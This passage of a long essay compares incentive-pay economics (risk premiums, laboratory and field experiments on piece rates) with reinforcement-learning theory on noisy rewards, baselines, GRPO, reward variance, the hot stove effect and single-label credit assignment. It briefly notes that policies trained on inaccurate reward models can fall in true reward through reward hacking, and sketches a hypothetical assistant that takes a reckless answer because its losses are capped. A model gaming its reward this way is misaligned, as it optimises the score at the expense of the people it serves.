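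Finally, the way risk is measured can by itself create a negative relationship between risk and ownership. An executive with $10 million to invest can own 10% of a $100 million firm but only 0.1% of a $10 billion firm. If each firm's value typically swings by 30% a year, the swing is $30 million at the small firm and $3 billion at the large one. Measured in dollars, risk is 100 times higher at the large firm, where the executive's ownership share is 100 times smaller, even if nobody is risk-averse. Measuring risk as percentage volatility avoids this problem but doesn't separate luck from changes that the executive could have foreseen and used.

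### Experiments that add risk to a contract

In a laboratory, researchers can add luck to the results without changing anything else. In 2019 the economists Brice Corgnet and Roberto Hernán-González published what seems to have been the first such test of the trade-off. One participant offered another a fixed wage and a share of output for adding up numbers. In some groups, a random shock also affected output. They report that the shock reduced the average piece rate by 8.1%, or about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.34).

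Chowdhury and Karakostas (2019), in *An experimental investigation of the ‘tenuous trade-off’ between risk and incentives*, had participants choose an effort level instead of doing arithmetic, so everyone knew exactly what effort cost. They recruited 360 students in England and made half employers and half employees. The employer offered a fixed wage and a piece rate. The employee then chose an effort level e between 5 and 10, at a cost of e² in the experimental currency, and each unit of effort earned the employer 50. Students played ten rounds with changing partners, and the first three rounds were practice.

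The researchers ran three versions. In one there was no luck, in another luck affected only the employee's pay, and in the third it affected both sides. The average results were:

| | Piece rate | Fixed wage | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 16.5 | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| Employee bears risk | 14.4 | 72.8 | 6.9 |
| Both bear risk | 15.4 | 78.9 | 7.0 |

The piece rate was 13% lower when the employee bore the risk than when there was no risk (p = 0.034). No other difference between versions was significant, including the fall in the piece rate when both sides bore risk.

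Chowdhury and Karakostas had predicted a much larger fall in the piece rate, from 20 to 13.4, but they assumed an implausible degree of caution. Their formula for the best piece rate is 50/(1 + 5r), where r measures risk aversion, and a rate of 20 is enough to get the maximum effort of 10. Risk therefore lowers the best rate only if r is above 0.3 per unit of the experimental currency, which was worth 2p. Someone with r = 0.3 would give up nearly 18 units to avoid a coin flip between winning and losing 20 units (40p). Chowdhury and Karakostas used 0.549, an average from a separate lottery test. With more ordinary caution, the formula predicts no fall. The employers did shift pay from the piece rate towards safer terms, but probably not because of the calculation in the model. They might simply have thought it unfair for someone's pay to depend too much on luck.

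The evidence on individual employers is similar. Chowdhury and Karakostas's regression only partly supports their conclusion that more cautious employers offered lower piece rates, as if they assumed that employees shared their caution. Each extra step on the caution scale goes with a piece rate 0.34 lower in the other two versions, but 0.23 higher in the version where only the employee bore risk, which is where the employee's caution should have mattered most clearly.

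The employees fit the linear model better. For a given contract, luck had no detectable effect on how hard they worked, as the model predicts. They worked harder for higher piece rates, but the increase was only about half what the payoffs justified. They also worked slightly harder for a higher fixed wage, which the model doesn't predict and looks like reciprocity.

In 2023, Corgnet and colleagues ran an experiment without an employer. They asked 237 participants from a French laboratory's pool how much fixed pay they would need to accept a risky contract instead of a certain €10. In one question, the contract paid a fixed sum plus either €2.80 or €7.00 with even odds. The gamble is worth €4.90 on average, so someone indifferent to risk would want a fixed sum of €5.10. Participants also priced a riskier version, which paid €2.10 or €7.70 and had the same average. They priced 15 such pairs,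 with different odds and incentive strengths, for a total of 3,555 comparisons. Participants wanted more fixed pay for the riskier version in 50% of comparisons, the same amount in 31% and less in 20%.

This happened even among people who seemed to like risk. Participants who accepted less than the risk-neutral sum for the smaller gamble wanted more for the larger one 60% of the time, compared with 51% for participants who had been cautious. Corgnet and colleagues explain this with a theory in which people overweight small chances of a gain but also value each extra euro less than the last.

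Part of the 60% may be an artefact, because the answer for the smaller gamble is used in both classifications. A participant who carelessly names too low a sum for that gamble looks like a risk-lover, and a normal answer for the larger gamble then looks like a demand for more. Averages are less affected by such mistakes, and they still support the paper's explanation. In three of the 15 pairs, participants on average accepted less than the risk-neutral sum for the smaller gamble, and in all three the average was higher for the larger gamble.

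This experiment shows that people demand compensation for bearing risk, but it included no employer who might weaken incentives in response. Evidence on whether risk leads to weaker incentives is mixed. Corgnet and colleagues cite a 2021 laboratory study by Thomas Dohmen and co-authors in which output risk did not lead workers to ask for lower piece rates.

### Experiments on how people respond to outcome pay

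In the Ugandan tenancy experiment, tenants took more risks when outcome pay put more of their income at stake. Burchardi and colleagues found that tenants who kept 75% of the crop used 120% more fertilizer and 29% more tools than tenants who kept 50%. The tenants who kept 75% also planted more maize, tomatoes and peanuts, whose yields depend more on rainfall than bean yields do. The researchers attribute about half of the 60% rise in output to greater inputs and the other half to greater risk-taking.

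The design also isolates the effect of risk. All the tenants who received a lump sum kept 50% of the crop, but half of them got part of the payment as a lottery with the same average value. Tenants with the lottery took slightly fewer farming risks, and their output was a little lower, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The final sample was fairly small for detecting such differences. Burchardi and colleagues list 228 farmers in the first season and 192 in the second, with 31 villages assigned to the safe payment and 34 to the lottery.

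In the linear model, effort is e = b/c, so raising the tenants' share from 1/2 to 3/4 should raise average output by 50%, not far from the 60% increase that the tenants achieved. The match is partly luck, because the model leaves out the choice of crop.

The experiment can't show why landlords choose a 50% share, because the researchers set the shares. But the incomes suggest a reason other than risk. Bocconi University's *Field experiment finds simple change could boost agricultural productivity* reports that with a 75% share, tenants' income rose by 140% and landlords' fell by 20%. So if a plot used to yield 100, with 50 for each side, it now yields 160, with 120 for the tenant and 40 for the landlord. The tenant could compensate the landlord with a fixed payment of 10 and still come out ahead, unless the extra fertilizer and work cost more than 60. If poor tenants can't promise such a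 payment, landlords will keep the lower share even if nobody minds risk.

Attitudes to risk can also change how much people respond to a given contract. Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2009), in *The Impact of Risk Aversion and Stress on the Incentive Effect*, compared students' performance for fixed pay and for pay per correct answer. Their model differs from the linear one in that luck multiplies effort instead of adding to it, so a person who works harder also takes on more risk. If the multiplier averages 1 and has variance v, the best effort is

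e = (b + f)/(c + rb²v)

where f is the satisfaction that a person gets from the work itself.

Let c and v be 1 and f be 1/2. Under fixed pay (b = 0), everyone puts in an effort of 0.5. Under outcome pay (b = 1), effort is 1.5 for a person with r = 0, 0.75 for one with r = 1, and 0.3 for one with r = 4, which is less than under fixed pay. Risk-averse workers cost more to hire in this model, as they do in the linear model, but here they also work less.

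Cadsby and colleagues tested this first on 115 students in Brisbane, who made words from sets of seven letters for either 20 cents a word or a flat A$2.20 a round. Over two rounds of each, they averaged 21.1 words under outcome pay and 18.9 under fixed pay. The more cautious students, judged by their choices among ten pairs of lotteries, improved less under outcome pay (p = 0.017). The correlation was −0.22, so caution accounted for about 5% of the differences in improvement. A quarter of the students did worse when their pay depended on results.

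In a second study, 60 students in Canada added two-digit numbers. They averaged 30.0 correct answers for outcome pay and 26.8 for fixed pay, and again the more cautious improved less. This time the researchers also counted attempts and asked about stress. More cautious students attempted fewer problems for outcome pay, as the model predicts. On average, students rated their stress 4.5 out of 5 for outcome pay and 2.3 for fixed pay. More cautious students reported a larger increase, which may have made them perform worse for the same effort.

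### How far risk explains human pay

In most contract records, incentives are either unrelated to risk or stronger where risk is higher. In two laboratory experiments, however, employers offered piece rates 8% to 13% lower once they or the researchers had made the worker's pay depend partly on luck. Both findings can be right. Records are hard to interpret because employers can choose their workers, leave decisions to them or move to a different line of business, and the laboratory employers could do none of these. Risk probably weakens incentives somewhat, and other considerations probably outweigh it in many real jobs.

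The laboratory figures may understate the effect of risk. Chowdhury and Karakostas paid an average of £9.60, and people who accept a gamble over a few pounds may refuse one over a year's harvest. Cadsby and colleagues note that people choose more cautiously in lottery tests when the stakes are larger. Students also aren't a random sample of workers. Cautious people can avoid jobs with outcome pay, so the workers whom employers pay by results may be more willing than average to take risks.

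If c and r are similar across jobs, the formula rules out the argument that all jobs are so risky that employers keep incentives weak everywhere and differences between jobs are too small to matter. Where b is close to zero, doubling the variance should halve it, so weak incentives should be the most sensitive to risk. Executives have very weak incentives by this measure, but only three of the 11 studies of them found the predicted relationship.

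The evidence suggests that replacing workers with an agent that has r = 0 would remove only part of employers' reason for paying for hours and methods. Employers seem to decide largely by how easily they can supervise the work, how much they leave to the worker and whether the worker can afford a loss, and all of these considerations remain when the agent is indifferent to risk. If risk were the main reason, such an agent would make most of the practice pointless. This inference is about employers' practice and not about the linear model, whose advice employers don't seem to have followed very closely.

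## Learning theory on the cost of noisy rewards

A tenant in the linear model already knows that an extra unit of effort adds one unit to the average harvest. A learner has to estimate such effects from the rewards it receives, and noise makes the estimates less accurate. So even when r is zero and noise requires no extra pay, it still requires the designer to run more trials.

### Counting trials

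After each trial, policy-gradient methods estimate how to change the policy with the formula

(R − baseline) × ∇log π(action)

Here R is the reward, and π(action) is the probability the policy gave the action it took. The term ∇log π is the rate at which the log of that probability changes as the policy's adjustable numbers change. In the two-action policy with one adjustable number θ, ∇log π is 1 − p after action A and −p after action B, where p is the probability of A.

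Suppose A and B are equally likely to be chosen, A's average reward is Δ higher than B's, and the noise in each reward has variance σ². The estimate then has mean Δ/4 and variance (σ² + k²)/4, where k is the distance between the baseline and the average reward. If Δ = 0.1, σ = 1 and k = 0, the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.5, 20 times as large. A single trial therefore contains almost no information about which action is better.

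More trials help because the errors partly cancel. After n trials of each action, the difference between the two average rewards has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For the true gap Δ to be z times as large as that, the learner needs

n = 2z²σ²/Δ²

trials of each action. With z = 1.96, the better action will have the higher average 97.5% of the time.

| Noise (σ) | Gap between actions (Δ) | Trials of each action |
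|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 768 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3,073 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3,073 |
| 10 | 1 | 768 |

Doubling the noise quadruples the number of trials, and so does halving the gap. The last row repeats the first row with every reward multiplied by 10, and the number of trials stays the same because the noise and the gap grow by the same factor.

Averaging the policy-gradient estimates takes the same number of trials, 1,537 in total. A real learner updates its policy sooner, but the designer has to keep the steps small enough for the errors to cancel over many updates, so noisier rewards still slow training.

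The total also rises if the policy rarely tries one of the actions. It is

N = z²σ²/(Δ²p(1 − p))

which gives 1,537 at even odds but about 39,000 if the policy chooses A only 1% of the time.

### Trials and risk premiums

The risk premium, rb²σ²/2, is also proportional to σ². If the standard deviation of the harvest doubles and the tenant's share stays the same, the premium quadruples, as does the number of trials. The two quantities differ in most other ways.

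The landlord pays the premium every season, and in the worked example with r = 2 and b = 1/3 it is 1/9 per tenant. A designer runs the trials once and can then copy the policy and use it as often as needed. If a chatbot goes on to answer a million questions, 1,537 trials amount to about one for every 650 answers. The designer has to run more trials only if the task changes and the system needs retraining.

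The landlord can also reduce the premium by weakening incentives. When σ² rises from 1 to 4, the best share falls from 1/3 to 1/9 and the premium falls from 0.11 to 0.05, but the tenant also works less. The designer of a learning system gains nothing by shrinking every reward, because the noise shrinks in proportion.

The designer can choose how certain to be. Suppose the worse action loses 0.1 each time somebody uses the policy, and a trial costs 0.05. Picking an action at random without trials loses 0.05 per use on average, or 50 over 1,000 uses. Running 1,537 trials would cost 77, so it is better to guess. Over a million uses, guessing loses 50,000, so the trials are well worth their cost.

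### Baselines and peer comparison

Setting a good baseline is one of the easiest ways to reduce noise. Subtracting a constant from every reward changes the average update by that constant times (1 − p)p − p(1 − p), which is zero, so the baseline doesn't affect what the learner ends up preferring, but it does affect the variance through k. If rewards average 3 and the baseline is 0, k² is 9, and the learner needs 7,683 trials of each action instead of 768.

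The baseline can also differ from one trial to the next. Language models answer prompts of very different difficulty, so an average answer to an easy prompt may score higher than an excellent answer to a hard one. Subtracting each prompt's typical score removes that source of noise.

Economists call this relative performance evaluation. In a 1982 paper on teams, Holmström showed that paying workers relative to their peers helps only if the same luck affects all of them. Suppose rain that falls on every farm in the valley accounts for three-quarters of the variance in a tenant's harvest. A landlord who pays for the difference between this harvest and the average of many neighbours' harvests cuts the variance from 1 to 1/4. With r = 2, the best share rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and the surplus doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. With r = 0, the comparison adds no surplus.

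The comparison is useful to a learner even though r is zero. If prompt difficulty accounts for three-quarters of the noise, a perfect baseline for each prompt cuts the trials needed per action from 768 to 192.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models, approximates such a baseline. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. With groups of eight, the average is a little noisy, so the learner in the example needs about 220 trials per action instead of 192. Workers who know that their employer will compare them can sabotage each other or agree to work less hard. GRPO avoids sabotage as long as the model generates the answers separately and they can't affect each other's scores.

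But the baseline must not depend on the action. If a designer predicted each score from the length of the finished answer and subtracted the prediction, the model would get no credit for choosing a good length. A landlord would make the same mistake by adjusting a tenant's pay for weeds, which the tenant can control, as well as for bad weather.

Extra signals about the action also become useful again. The overseer with an error variance of 9 was worth nothing to a landlord with a risk-neutral tenant. But if a designer adds the overseer's report to the reward in the best proportion, the effective variance falls from 1 to 0.9 and the number of trials per action falls from 768 to about 691. An overseer as accurate as the harvest would halve the original variance and number of trials. Holmström's theorem about informative signals therefore has a counterpart in training, where the benefit is saved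 time rather than reduced risk. The overseer must still be right on average, and the reports are worth using only if they cost less than the trials they replace.

### Noise and useful differences

A learner needs the differences in reward that come from the quality of its actions, so it would be a mistake to make all rewards as similar as possible. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure these differences by "reward variance", the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the answers a policy currently produces. They warn in a footnote that this shouldn't be confused with the variance of gradient estimates, which is the kind that noise increases.

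With two actions, reward variance is p(1 − p)Δ². The formula for the total number of trials then becomes

N = z² × noise variance / reward variance

In the first example, the noise variance is 1 and the reward variance is 0.0025. A designer who saw only the scores' total variance, 1.0025, couldn't tell how little of it came from the reward.

Razin and colleagues show that low reward variance slows training even without noise, assuming the policy gradient can be calculated exactly. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. Training slows because the gradient shrinks when likely answers get similar scores, and so do the higher derivatives that might otherwise let it recover quickly.

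A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly. Suppose a policy gives each of two answers about half the time and almost never gives a third, which is the best. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 1, in the correct order, but its reward variance is only 0.000025. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.5. It wrongly ranks the second answer above the third, but its reward variance is 0.25, 10,000 times as high. Training with this second model will shift the policy from the first answer to the second much faster.

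If both models must use the same scale, multiplying all the scores by a constant wouldn't help the first model catch up, because most of its range is taken up by an answer that the policy rarely gives. For the same reason, a reward model that works well for one policy may work badly for another that gives different answers.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using several reward models on a common scale. They used a separate, high-quality reward model as a substitute for human preferences, and flattened its scores to make one reward model with perfect rankings but low reward variance. Training with that model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on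 the language model's own answers. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so they are better evidence that accuracy isn't enough than of how much reward variance matters in general.

The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training went on. Inaccurate models worked well in the first few passes, but with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking.

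GRPO usually also divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which makes updates large even when the scores are close together. This can speed up training if small differences in score reflect real differences in quality. If the answers are equally good and the grader is slightly inconsistent, the division magnifies the noise. Because every score in the group is divided by the same number, the ratio of noise to useful differences stays the same, and this ratio determines how many trials are needed.

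### Learners that come to avoid noise

So far, the learner's preferences have depended only on average rewards. This isn't true of every learner, because many choose which actions to gather data on, and an unlucky early result from an action can stop them from trying it again.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a coin flip that gives 1 or −1. It takes the coin flip until its running total falls below zero, then always takes the certain 0. Half of these learners stop after the first flip, and only about 8% are still flipping after 100. They look risk-averse, although their rule takes no account of risk.

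Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, prove a similar result for ε-greedy, a standard algorithm. It records the average reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest average, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. When the algorithm faces the same choice between a certain 0 and a coin flip between 1 and −1, the probability that it takes the certain 0 approaches 1 as the number of trials grows.

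The theorem requires that one action have a constant reward and that no other action have a higher average reward. The other actions' rewards must be symmetric around their averages. ε must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring. Setting ε to 1/t on trial t meets this condition. Haupt and Narayanan state the theorem for continuous distributions, such as a reward anywhere between −1 and 1. An earlier version of their paper, *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022), states that it also holds for the coin flip.

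The proof tracks the running total of the risky action's rewards. While the total is above zero, the algorithm takes the risky action on almost every trial, so any overestimate is soon corrected. While the total is below zero, the algorithm takes the risky action only when it explores. With ε = 1/t, this happens about once in 2,000 trials by trial 1,000, so an underestimate can last a very long time. The total is a random walk that changes often while above zero and rarely while below it, so it spends nearly all its time below.

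ε-greedy's preference for the safe action differs from risk aversion in the economists' sense. A worker with a positive r would permanently give up some average income to avoid a gamble. ε-greedy would not, because in the long run it takes the action with the highest average reward, however noisy that reward is. In the theorem, the actions have equal average rewards, so preferring the safe one does not lower the average reward.

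The learner can lose a lot of reward during this delay, though. In one of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, the safe action gave a reward of 0 and the risky one gave between −1 and 1.2, averaging 0.1. After 1,000 trials, the algorithm still took the safe action more than half the time. By the earlier reasoning, a learner needs to try that risky action about 155 times to be reasonably sure that its average reward is above 0. With three actions to explore and ε = 1/t, the learner would try it through random exploration only two or three times in 1,000 trials.

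Haupt and Narayanan are concerned that this could harm people. For example, a lender's algorithm might reject applicants from a group whose credit histories are more variable, even if they are as likely to repay as everyone else. It would then collect little evidence that it was wrong.

They offer two corrections. One divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the algorithm chose the action. A reward from an action with a probability of 1 in 2,000 then counts about 45 times as much as one from an action the algorithm was almost certain to take. This makes the random walk equally variable above and below zero, because the rarer steps are larger. They prove that the correction removes the bias when there are two actions, both with an average reward of 0 and one with a constant reward, and ε falls more slowly than 1/√t. In simulations, the bias returned when they added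 a third action or reduced exploration.

Dividing by the full probability gives an unbiased estimate of each action's average reward. But in the simulation it made the algorithm favour the risky action, because steps below zero are then so large that the walk rarely stays there.

The other correction adds a bonus to each action's average:

ρ√(log t / number of times tried)

On trial 1,000, the bonus is 0.83ρ for an action that the algorithm has tried 10 times and 0.09ρ for one that it has tried 900 times. The algorithm therefore tries an action again after a few bad early results. This works for any number of actions if ρ is large enough. In a simulation with ρ = 0.02, the algorithm still favoured the safe action.

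Denrell and March describe a trade-off in any such remedy. Learners that adapt more slowly or less precisely take more risks and try more new things, but they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even when a learner samples options that seem worse less often instead of abandoning them. Most learners that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule also underestimate an option's average value. However, Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, ran two experiments in which the odds changed over time, and the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. This may be because changing odds give people a reason to return to an option that has done badly.

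Learning can become much harder when a designer asks for low variance. *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning* (Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao, 2018) studies learners that trade average reward against variance. A learner that cares only about the average can keep its worst-case total loss over T trials to roughly √T, so its loss per trial shrinks towards zero. For the risk-averse learner, the worst-case total loss is at least proportional to T. Trying different actions adds variance, which this learner is supposed to avoid.

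### The shape of the update

How a learner adjusts its behaviour after a reward can also make it risk-averse. Oyarzun and Sarin (2011), in *Learning and Risk Aversion*, study rules that change the probabilities of actions after each payoff. They ask which rules make the safest action more likely on average, whatever the payoffs. Among other things, such a rule must make the new probability of the chosen action a concave function of the payoff, so that each extra unit of payoff raises that probability by less than the one before. A risk-neutral rule must be linear in the payoff.

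Some learning models are risk-neutral and others are risk-averse. In Cross's rule, a payoff x between 0 and 1 raises the probability of the chosen action from p to p + (1 − p)x. This is linear in x, so the rule is risk-neutral. In the Roth–Erev rule, each action has a score, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total score. Each payoff is added to the score of the action that produced it. If two actions start with scores of 1, a certain payoff of 1 raises the chosen action's probability to 66.7%, while a coin flip between 0 and 2 raises it to 62.5% on average. This aversion may fade with experience, because each payoff has less effect as the scores grow.

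Oyarzun and Sarin also prove that, with slow-moving versions of some risk-averse rules, the learner will probably settle on the safest action. Their results don't cover rules that choose actions by average past payoff, such as ε-greedy.

The policy-gradient update to θ is linear in the reward, but the resulting change in an action's probability is not. In the earlier example, a certain reward of 1 moved the probability of A from 50% to 56.2%. The noisy reward of 3 or −1 moves it to 77.7% or 32.1%, an average of 54.9%. With a step size of 0.1 instead of 1, the certain and noisy averages agree to within 0.002 percentage points. The effect isn't consistently cautious, because if A starts out unlikely, the curve of probability against θ bends the other way and noise can raise A's average probability. Noise therefore leaves the average update to θ exactly unchanged, and the average change in behaviour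 approximately unchanged when steps are small.

### Agents that can run out of money

An agent can act cautiously or recklessly even if it already knows the odds and maximises average total reward. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the task ends, and the agent never bears losses beyond what it had.

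In one example, an agent has $1 and can choose a silver coin that always pays $1 or a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with even odds. With ten rounds to play, it should start with silver, because taking silver every time yields $11, while starting with gold yields about $10 on average because half the time the agent goes broke and the game ends. With three rounds, it should start with gold, which yields $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. The agent gives up little by going broke with so few rounds left, and it can lose only the $1 it has. With a large enough budget, it takes the action with the highest average reward.

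The assistant is reckless for the same reason as a tenant with limited liability, and the usual remedy, a larger penalty for bad outcomes, fails. Suppose an assistant will lose its user if the user's satisfaction, now at 10, falls to zero, and it has one answer left to give. A moderate answer gains 10 with probability 90% and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed one gains 10 with probability 95% and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. But the assistant can't lose more than 10, so its own averages are 8 and 9, and it gives the detailed answer. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 doesn't change its choice. The designer has to raise the reward for safer answers or make the assistant's score include the full loss.

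These results are about perfect planning, and the paper does not cover how an agent would learn the odds. They apply to training only if the reward or the environment has a similar floor.

### What remains unknown about policy gradients

The proofs about ε-greedy don't cover policy-gradient training, which doesn't choose actions by comparing stored averages. But policy-gradient training also samples actions unevenly, since a policy that has moved away from an action seldom tries it again.

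The random-walk reasoning seems to imply that the simple two-action policy will favour the risky action. Suppose A pays 1 or −1, B always pays 0, and the baseline is 0, so only trials of A change θ. With a step size of 1, each trial of A moves θ up or down by 1 − p, where p is the probability of choosing A. When p is 90%, the variance of the change per trial is 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009. When p is 10%, it is 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081, nine times as much. The policy therefore moves away from a preference for the safe action more quickly than from a preference for the risky one, and should spend more time favouring the risky one. This argument is heuristic and covers a single policy with a fixed baseline, so a neural network or a policy with a different baseline might behave differently.

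Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO can cause a different bias, because the update is then no longer linear in the reward. The extreme case is a group of two, where the better answer gets 1 and the worse one gets −1, however large the gap. Suppose a safe answer scores 0, while a risky one scores 10 with probability 20% and −1 otherwise. The risky answer is better by 1.2 on average, but it loses four comparisons out of five, so training moves away from it. If the risky answer instead scored 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −1,000 in the other, training would favour it. In groups of two, the method favours answers that usually win, so it is neither risk-averse nor indifferent to risk. Larger groups preserve more information about the size of the gaps, but a rare extreme score still increases the standard deviation it is divided by.

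Language models can also adapt within a conversation, without changes to their weights. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes models that chose repeatedly between options. They turned small, accidental early differences into stable preferences that later evidence did little to change. This resembles the hot stove effect, but a model that sticks with its first choice may stick with a risky option as readily as a safe one.

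## Learning theory on one final reward against a reward for every step

A tenant with a poor harvest often has some idea which job went wrong, but a learner that gets a single score at the end of a task doesn't know which of its H steps gained or lost points. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) compares it to finding the faulty step when a semiconductor wafer fails its final test after a hundred stages of fabrication. The problem gives designers a reason unrelated to risk for scoring each step, which is a form of input pay.

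### One total for a hundred choices

Suppose a task has 100 steps. At each step the learner chooses between a good action, which adds 1 to the final score, and a bad one, which adds nothing. There is no luck and the grader makes no mistakes. If the designer scores every step, the learner can tell from a single attempt which action is right at each step.

If the designer reports only the total, a score of 53 doesn't show which 53 actions earned it. The basic policy-gradient method applies the same total to every action in the attempt, so after an above-average score it makes the 47 bad actions more probable along with the 53 good ones. Good actions still become more probable on average, because attempts that contain them score higher. But for any one step, the other 99 choices add noise to the total with a variance of 99/4. A learner that chooses at random needs about 190 trials of each action,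 or 380 attempts, by the formula for counting trials.

A cleverer learner could treat the totals as simultaneous equations. It could work out every step in 101 attempts by making one attempt and then 100 more that each change a single action. In this example, the extra attempts needed with a single score come partly from the information the score leaves out and partly from how the learner uses the score.

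### What the data have to cover

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how much of the disadvantage of seeing only a final reward is unavoidable. They mainly study offline learners, which work from a fixed record of past attempts and can't try anything new. For each attempt, the record lists the situations the system met (states), the actions it took, and the total reward. Their method assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the completed record.

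Errors in the estimated step rewards could cancel. If the method overrates step 3 by 1 and underrates step 4 by 1, every total is still correct. This is harmless if it happens in every attempt, because the errors affect all policies equally, but it could mislead the learner if it happens only after certain actions. However, when past attempts often pass through the same state, they combine different beginnings with different endings, so errors that cancel in one combination show up in the total of another.

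The method therefore depends on coverage, meaning that the past attempts include enough examples of what a better policy would do. Jia and colleagues distinguish two ways to measure it. Step-level coverage compares how often a given action in a given state occurs under the better policy and in the data. Whole-attempt coverage makes the same comparison for complete sequences of actions. If the data come from random choices between two actions, and the better policy always takes the same one at any given step, each right action is twice as common under the better policy as in the data, so the step-level ratio is 2. Over 30 steps, the whole-attempt ratio is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

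Jia and colleagues prove that step-level coverage is enough. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error from estimating the step rewards is at most of the order of

√(H³C/n)

where C is the step-level ratio and n is the number of attempts. (The full bound also includes a term for how many reward functions the learner considers, one of which must be correct.) Doubling H multiplies the necessary data by eight, which is expensive but far from exponential.

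The theorem is much less useful for language models if each token counts as a step. The state is then all the text so far, so two answers that differ in their first word never reach the same state again. Step-level coverage therefore becomes whole-attempt coverage, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem helps more where different paths lead to the same state, such as when a robot can reach the same spot in a room by several routes.

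### The price of one label

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how many attempts are needed. Each of the H steps is worth up to 1, so the total can be as high as H. To get within ε of the best average total, an offline learner with good coverage needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts. They prove that this number is enough and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. On the same scale, the earlier bound from Jia and colleagues would be H⁵/ε².

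With step rewards, the known minimum number of attempts is H³/ε². A single label may therefore require up to H times as many attempts, or leave an error up to √H times as large after the same number. Part of the H⁴ growth with a single label arises because the maximum score also grows with H. If the designer accepts a loss of 5% of the maximum, ε is 0.05H, and the number of attempts grows as H² with a single label and at least as H with step rewards.

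A chain of 100 separate choices shows where the cost comes from. Let the right action raise the average reward of its step by 0.1. The number of trials depends on how the designer reports the reward:

| Feedback | Standard deviation | Trials of each action |
|---|---|---|
| A pass or fail for each step | 0.5 | 192 |
| The number of steps passed | 5 | about 19,200 |
| A single label of 0 or 100, correct on average | 50 | about 1.9 million |

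With the last kind of label, the whole attempt passes or fails at random, and better work is more likely to pass. Ren and Xie's theorem allows for labels this noisy. A designer who can instead report how many steps passed avoids most of the disadvantage, even without identifying which steps they were.

In this chain, step rewards reduce the number of trials by a factor of H², more than the general comparison implies, because the worst tasks for a learner with step rewards are harder than this one.

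Breaking the total into parts doesn't always help, though. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each attempt into m equal segments and give the learner a score for each. If each score is the sum of the segment's noisy rewards, a larger m hardly reduces the reward lost during learning. This is consistent with the table because Du and colleagues count the number of different states separately from the number of steps. A total is a poor substitute for step scores only when the steps involve different choices. If the same choice comes up at all 100 steps, a learner can take one action throughout. The gap in the total is then 10 instead of 0.1, and two attempts with each action give the learner about as much information as 192 step scores would.

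The results change if raters give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In Du and colleagues' model, the probability of a thumbs-up follows an S-shaped curve. Over a long segment, the total reward can be so high or low that the curve is flat, and good and slightly better work get the same verdict. For an attempt of H steps split into m segments, the loss then contains a factor of exp(H × r_max/(2m)), where r_max is the largest possible reward for a step. If H is 30 and r_max is 1, this factor is about 3.3 million for one verdict on the whole attempt, 148 for three segments and 4.5 for ten. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend both results to tasks with too many states to list, and find that equal segments give the best guarantee.

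### When every step has to be right

The polynomial bounds assume that the total is a sum, so an attempt gets partial credit for the steps it gets right. But a proof with one false step may get no credit, and Ren and Xie show that a single label can be almost useless in such cases.

A lock has H two-position switches and opens only if every switch is right. The data come from people who set the switches at random. Step-level coverage is good, since each switch is right in half of the attempts. But a random attempt opens the lock only once in 2^H times, and a failed attempt rules out just one combination. Ren and Xie prove that, for tasks of this kind, an offline learner needs more than 2^(H−2) attempts to guarantee an average success rate within 1/8 of the best.

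| Switches (H) | Possible combinations | Attempts needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 268 million |

If each switch were scored separately, one attempt would be enough at either length. If the label were the number of correct switches, a learner free to choose its attempts could solve the 30-switch lock in 31 attempts. So the exponential number of attempts comes from combining an all-or-nothing task with an all-or-nothing label.

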